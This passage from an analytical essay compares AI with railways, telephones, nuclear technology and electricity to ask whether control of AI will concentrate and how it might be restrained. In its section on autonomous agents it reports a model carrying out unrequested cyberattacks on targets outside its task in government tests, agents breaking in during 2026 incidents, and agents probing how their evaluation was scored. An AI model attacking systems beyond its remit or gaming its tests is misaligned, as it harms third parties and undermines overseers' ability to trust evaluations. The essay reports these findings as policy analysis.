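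### Are the conditions for restraint present?

Several conditions recur in the cases where restraint worked, and their absence helps to explain some of the failures.

| Condition | Earlier cases | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An authority that can compel the controller | Congress over railways; nobody over the superpowers in 1946 | Present over companies, absent between the United States and China |
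| Something outsiders can measure | Freight rates, layers of ownership, nuclear material | Computing power and prices, but less so what a model can do |
| An organised group with a stake in change | Farmers and merchants, software exporters | Scattered |
| An event that makes delay costly | The *Wabash* ruling, Insull's collapse, the Cuban missile crisis | AI agents' break-ins in 2026, with a voluntary response so far |
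| A government that does not need the controller to stay large | Absent for AT&T in 1956 | Doubtful |

Supporters of AI regulation have yet to find an equivalent of the Midwestern farmers. *AI Needs a Grange* (Lehrer and de Quesada Covey, 2026) takes the farmers' movement as a model because the movement held that decisions should be made close to the people they affect. Local people have some influence over data centres because developers need land, power and often planning permission. But a developer who has not yet started building can choose another county, whereas a railway could not move its track to escape a hostile state. Local opposition may therefore win better terms for a town without changing who controls the computers.

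Businesses that buy AI could be a more effective group, as the merchants and software exporters were. They have money and lawyers, and would suffer directly if a few suppliers raised prices or copied their products. Many can now switch to another developer, which protects them but gives them less reason to campaign. If that competition disappeared, they would become more interested in regulation, but the remaining suppliers would by then be harder to restrain.

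National security could be the largest obstacle. The Defense Department helped keep AT&T intact during the Cold War, and American officials now see leading AI companies as an advantage over China. The government may therefore accept safety rules that don't limit the companies' size, but resist a break-up or compulsory licensing that might help a foreign rival. The 1956 decree suggests that such a compromise can still do some good, since Bell's patents helped new firms in other industries even though AT&T controlled the telephone network for another 28 years.

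## Where do comparisons between AI and earlier technologies fail?

A lesson from an earlier technology, such as the value of AT&T's patents to new firms, applies to AI only if AI is similar in the way that mattered. People who think AI is unlike earlier technologies usually point to six differences. Trained models can be copied, private companies lead the work, no disaster has yet made the danger obvious, progress is fast, AI systems can pursue tasks on their own, and AI may speed up AI research. Few of these are unique to AI, and some make concentrated power less likely.

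### Copying a trained model

Training a frontier model takes months and a huge amount of computing power, but the result is a file of numbers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit in a one-terabyte file, which a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about two and a quarter hours. The owner would still have the original and might not notice the theft.

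People can copy an AI model, as they can other software, but they cannot copy a railway, a power station or a kilogram of enriched uranium. The evidence is strong, because developers publish open-weight models and thousands of people run them. Earlier software also spread this way. Encryption software spread despite American export controls, and the hacking tool that the Shadow Brokers published in 2017 was a copy.

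A stolen AI model takes far less work to use than a stolen bomb design. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely. But Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium, and they did not test the bomb until 1949. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites historical research showing that information about weapon design is often not enough to build a weapon. Someone who steals a trained model already has the result of the expensive training stage and needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

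Ideas are also hard to keep secret. In the late 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish their work on fission. Hatz cites one researcher's view that Szilard's success was at best limited or ambiguous. She also cites Toby Ord's argument that the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the atomic bomb. Rival teams would then stay close behind, leaving the leader little time to work on safety.

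Leaks and open releases give more people access to AI, which makes concentrated control less likely and misuse more likely. But copying also gives more power to whoever has the most chips. A mill owner who wanted a thousand more weavers had to hire and train each one, whereas a company with one model that programs well can run as many copies as its chips allow. A stolen model also falls behind within months unless the thief can improve it.

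### Are AI chips like uranium?

Sastry and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and several universities, compare training a model with enriching uranium. Mills turn uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into fuel or, with more enrichment, material for a bomb. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train more or less capable models. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both can be monitored. The comparison is inexact because chips do the processing, which makes them more like centrifuges than uranium, and makes a data centre the equivalent of an enrichment plant.

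The comparison between AI and nuclear technology works best for supply. Inspectors can count chips and estimate their computing power, just as they can measure the quantity and enrichment of uranium. Chips may even be easier to control at the source, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which countries coordinate their nuclear export rules, covers dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

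Sastry and colleagues also describe where the comparison between AI chips and nuclear material fails. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them the way they detect nuclear material, and inspectors lose one of their main ways to check a country's records. The smuggling of chips into China is consistent with this difficulty. Highly enriched uranium also has few uses, while a capable model has many. Most seriously, nuclear history has no equivalent to the publication of a trained model, which lets people with moderate expertise skip training, the stage that needs the most chips.

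The amount of the controlled input needed also falls faster for AI than for nuclear weapons. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a developer would need about 81 times less after four years. Better bomb designs also reduced the uranium a weapon needs, but only by a factor of a few. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on computing may delay access to an ability rather than prevent it.

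The uranium comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to slowing the training of new frontier models but a poor guide to stopping the use of existing ones. It also understates the danger to liberty, because an authority that rations uranium has power over bombs and one source of electricity, while one that rations computing could decide which hospitals, newspapers and political parties may use AI on a large scale. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of such controls and recommend exempting small-scale computing.

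### Private companies in the lead

The American government controlled nuclear technology from the start. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants for the Manhattan Project, but as contractors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissile material, and Congress did not allow private ownership until 1964.

Companies lead the development of AI and pay for most of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". They estimate that the original Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The five large technology companies discussed earlier invested the equivalent of about 1.3 per cent of GDP in 2025, though some of it was not for AI. President Truman did not have to ask a company for the atomic bomb. But when Anthropic developed Mythos, a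 model with advanced cyberattack abilities, the White House had to seek access to it, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*.

It is well documented that private companies, rather than governments, have led AI's development, but this distinguishes AI mainly from fission. Private companies also built American railways, telegraph lines and power stations. AI's history so far is therefore closer to theirs, which suggests that regulation comes late and depends on organised groups such as farmers or merchants.

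Private control of a technology can also end quickly. In 1917 the US Navy took over most of the country's radio stations, and that December the federal government took control of the railways, which it returned to their owners in 1920. A government that thought AI was decisive for its security could take over data centres in the same way.

Competition among several companies disperses control more than a single state programme would. But the heads of those companies are not elected, and courts and legislatures know less about their work than they would about a government department's. A government takeover would make the developers answerable to elected leaders, but it would also put the best models under the same command as the army and the police.

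### No equivalent of Hiroshima

After August 1945, it was clear what an atomic bomb could do. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the bomb's spectacular effect and the sense of international crisis made it politically possible, between 1944 and 1951, to propose plans as radical as the Baruch Plan.

AI has not yet caused a disaster that everyone recognises as one, and experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 alarmed governments but killed nobody. It is less certain that a disaster would lead to better rules, because the only evidence for this is the nuclear case, in which the opportunity passed without an agreement.

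Hiroshima also persuaded Stalin that he needed a bomb. Two weeks after the attack he created a special committee, headed by his security chief Lavrentiy Beria, to speed up the Soviet project. A dramatic demonstration of what AI can do could likewise start a race instead of a negotiation.

Like AI, most of the earlier technologies had no single shock comparable to Hiroshima. Steamboat accidents killed a few dozen people at a time until the explosion of the *Moselle* made it embarrassing to delay regulation further. The lack of one great shock therefore does not rule out regulation, but it makes harm more likely while governments wait for proof. Its effect on the concentration of power is less clear, because emergencies also help governments to centralise. Alarm over the bomb, for example, led the United States to impose official secrecy on nuclear research.

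### How quickly is AI spreading?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, though they don't claim that its effects will be small or predictable. They argue that a better model changes society through a long series of stages, each of which limits the speed of change: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows how much the delay costs.

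History offers some support for this, though the precedents don't supply a single timetable. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam brought substantial gains only after 1830, as Kishtainy's article for the IMF explains. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to make a difference. The economist Paul Krugman warns against relying on electrification alone as a precedent. He gives equal weight to two later booms. The one after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technologies, and the one in information technology faded disappointingly early.

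Progress in the first stage has been very fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for a model released in February 2025 and 320 minutes for one released that November, though METR later found that its method had overstated recent values by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 the best models were reaching 16 hours, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

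These results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument concerns the later stages. In their September 2025 reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that making a product available to millions of people is not the same as diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

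One of these examples also suggests how quickly a barrier can be removed. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically, so that users no longer had to pick one from a menu. OpenAI made that change in one release, but changing how a hospital divides work between doctors and nurses takes much longer.

Figures from 2026 mostly fit their account. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, or about 6 percentage points a year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. Electric motors' share of American factory power rose more slowly, by about 2.5 points a year between 1900 and 1930, but the AI survey counts any use at all. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect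 on their earnings had not risen in a year. In work that MIT Sloan summarised in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, so something other than writing code was limiting releases.

Slow adoption so far does not show that AI will follow electricity's path. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair because the early years of a slow transformation and a sudden one could look the same.

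Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that can be checked sooner. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, challenges the second prediction. It reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But giving to charity is not clearly against the giver's interests, so the result does not settle whether the prediction is wrong.

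Speed affects harm mainly by leaving institutions less time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological change of the twentieth century happening ten times faster. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Regulators would also have had less time if railways had developed ten times as fast. The 35 years of change between the first Granger laws and effective federal control of rates would have taken three and a half years, while elections and court cases would have taken as long as before.

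Rapid progress also favours concentration of power if laws against monopoly and abuse take effect only after a few firms have become too strong to restrain. That danger depends on how fast AI spreads through the economy and government. The evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast is much weaker than the evidence that its test results are improving unusually fast.

### Systems that pursue tasks on their own

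A user can give an AI agent a goal and let it choose the steps, which isn't possible with a railway, dynamo or reactor. The nearest precedents are computer worms such as NotPetya, which spread far beyond Ukraine, and engineered microbes, which reproduce without help. But a worm follows its program, and a microbe does not plan how to get past a particular obstacle.

The 2026 break-ins show that agents can cause harm that nobody asked for, and controlled tests give a better idea of how often this happens. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute with a pre-release version of the model. The institute switched off OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks and ran the model in a simulation. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared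 with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates would presumably be lower with the filters on, but the comparison suggests that greater capability does not automatically make a model more obedient.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first giving it the right values, and that such control does not seem particularly hard. They think many limits on an AI system's power should be outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a company can restrict an agent's internet access or require a person to approve payments. Such limits may still be useful, but in the 2026 incidents leading developers failed to contain their own agents, even though they had every reason to.

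Because of this difference, passing an inspection is weaker evidence of safety in use for an AI agent than it was for a steamboat boiler. A boiler that passed its pressure test would behave the same way on the river, whereas an agent can take account of the test itself. METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their evaluation was scored.

Agents that work without supervision make accidents more likely. They also make concentrated power more likely if they obey their owners and can replace workers and enforcers whose cooperation rulers once needed. An owner whose agents ignore instructions has less power than the number of agents suggests, but that lost power does not pass to the public.

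### Can AI speed up its own development?

Earlier technologies helped to produce themselves in a limited way. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers use computers to design chips, but people still did the inventing. If AI could invent too, each improvement in AI might help to produce the next.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of a century's progress in a decade on this possibility. They estimate that humanity's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms and improvements after training add to its effect. They calculate that the combined effect is equivalent to increasing training computation more than 30-fold a year. Once AI could do researchers' work, total research effort would grow much faster than it does now. But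 these are trends in the inputs to AI, and they do not show when AI will be able to replace researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics.

AI developers' own figures show rapid change in how they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. According to Help Net Security,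 a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

A smaller independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but they suggest that writing the code was not the hardest part of the research.

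A large share of the work does not imply an equally large increase in speed. Suppose AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and gave no help with the rest. The remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the project would go:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

Under these assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. In practice, AI also helps with tasks that people lead, but its own work takes time and people have to check the results.

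Measures of AI progress show no sustained doubling of its pace. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The score began rising about 90 per cent faster in spring 2024, but that was long before AI led a measurable share of the research. The effect of AI-led research may not be visible yet, since a model released in September reflects work from months earlier. AI help may also be keeping the pace steady as new ideas become harder to find.

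Whether the process could sustain itself depends on two quantities. Let *a* be how many times faster research goes after AI becomes twice as efficient, and *b* how many times more work the next doubling takes. Then:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × b ÷ a

Suppose the last doubling took 12 months and each new one takes 1.5 times as much work. If research speed also doubles each time, the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that takes less than 7, so progress accelerates. But if researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments that AI cannot speed up, doubling the speed of everything else makes research only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 1.33 times as fast. The next doubling then takes 13.5 months, so progress slows down even though AI does much of the work. Nobody has reliable figures for how much more work each doubling takes, or how much it speeds up research,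 when AI does most of the research.

Forecasts differ on whether AI will soon drive its own improvement. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts a self-sustaining loop within two to ten years and calls this the main disagreement between the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In a signed statement of July 2026, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict.

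This difference, if real, may matter most for concentration of power. The Soviet Union caught up with the American bomb in four years, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in four months. A leading developer whose models kept speeding up its own research could widen its lead over rivals, especially if it kept its best models for internal use. If progress slows instead, rivals will keep catching up.

### How the choice of analogy changes the conclusion

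Hendrycks and colleagues set aside comparisons of AI with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press because these fail to emphasise the danger to national security. They instead compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. From this comparison they derive Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, their plan for deterrence by sabotage, and a policy of keeping advanced chips and trained models away from terrorists.

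They reject the comparison with electricity because of what it emphasises, which doesn't show that weapons are a closer match. The ability to copy models also weakens their plan for deterrence. An attack on an enrichment plant destroys equipment that takes years to replace, but destroying a data centre does not destroy a model if a copy exists elsewhere. Sabotage would have to happen before training finished, which requires excellent intelligence about a rival's work. The third part of their strategy, competitiveness, treats a country's success in adopting AI as a source of national strength, which is the lesson Ding drew from electricity and machine tools.

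Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harms that nobody can predict. For example, hospitals would secure their computers instead of relying on a few developers to restrict access to dangerous models. This policy suits a technology that spreads slowly and fails in small ways, but it is riskier for biological weapons, where the first failure could be enormous.

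The two approaches could also lead to different mistakes about power. If Hendrycks and colleagues are wrong about the danger, governments that follow their advice will have helped a few companies and states keep AI to themselves without good reason. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the speed, society may still be preparing when someone gains a lead that nobody can counter.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, combines several analogies, treating AI as similar to nuclear technology in its worst risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects, and to earlier computing in its market structure. He proposes five tests for whether AI is breaking with the past:

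- whether simple trends still predict performance;
- whether systems improve themselves without human oversight;
- whether audits and incident reports reduce harm;
- whether computing, energy and data still limit progress;
- whether labour markets, schools and laws can adapt within years.

On the first, fourth and fifth tests, AI in late 2026 looks mostly continuous with earlier technologies. On the second, AI does a growing share of the research, but people still supervise it. The third is the most worrying, because developers' safeguards failed several times in one year. The tests would be more useful with thresholds, since two people could disagree about whether AI had passed, given the same evidence.

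Makrehchi also argues that no change in history has been too abrupt for institutions to absorb eventually. That is weak reassurance about AI, which may be able to do research itself, as no earlier technology could. Combining analogies can also lead to conflicting recommendations. Makrehchi recommends open standards to disperse power and export controls to contain dangerous abilities, but a government deciding whether to permit an open-weight release may have to choose between those two goals.

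Each difference between AI and earlier technologies weakens a particular inference from history, as the table shows.

| Difference | Separates AI mainly from | Evidence for the difference | Historical inference it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models can be copied | Fission, railways, electricity | Strong | Guarding a scarce material keeps a technology in few hands |
| The same result needs less computing each year | Fission | Good, if the trend continues | A limit on a physical input stays effective for decades |
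| Private companies lead | Fission | Strong | The state controls a dangerous technology from the start |
| No disaster has made the danger plain | Fission | Strong that none has happened, weak on whether it matters | Shared alarm gives radical proposals a hearing |
| Progress is fast | Railways, electricity | Strong for abilities, weak for use across the economy | Legislatures have decades to correct their first attempts |
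| Agents pursue tasks on their own | All seven earlier technologies | Good that it happens, poor on how often in ordinary use | A machine that passes inspection will be safe in use |
| AI speeds up AI research | All seven, in degree | Good for some help, weak for a self-sustaining loop | Rivals catch up with a technological leader |
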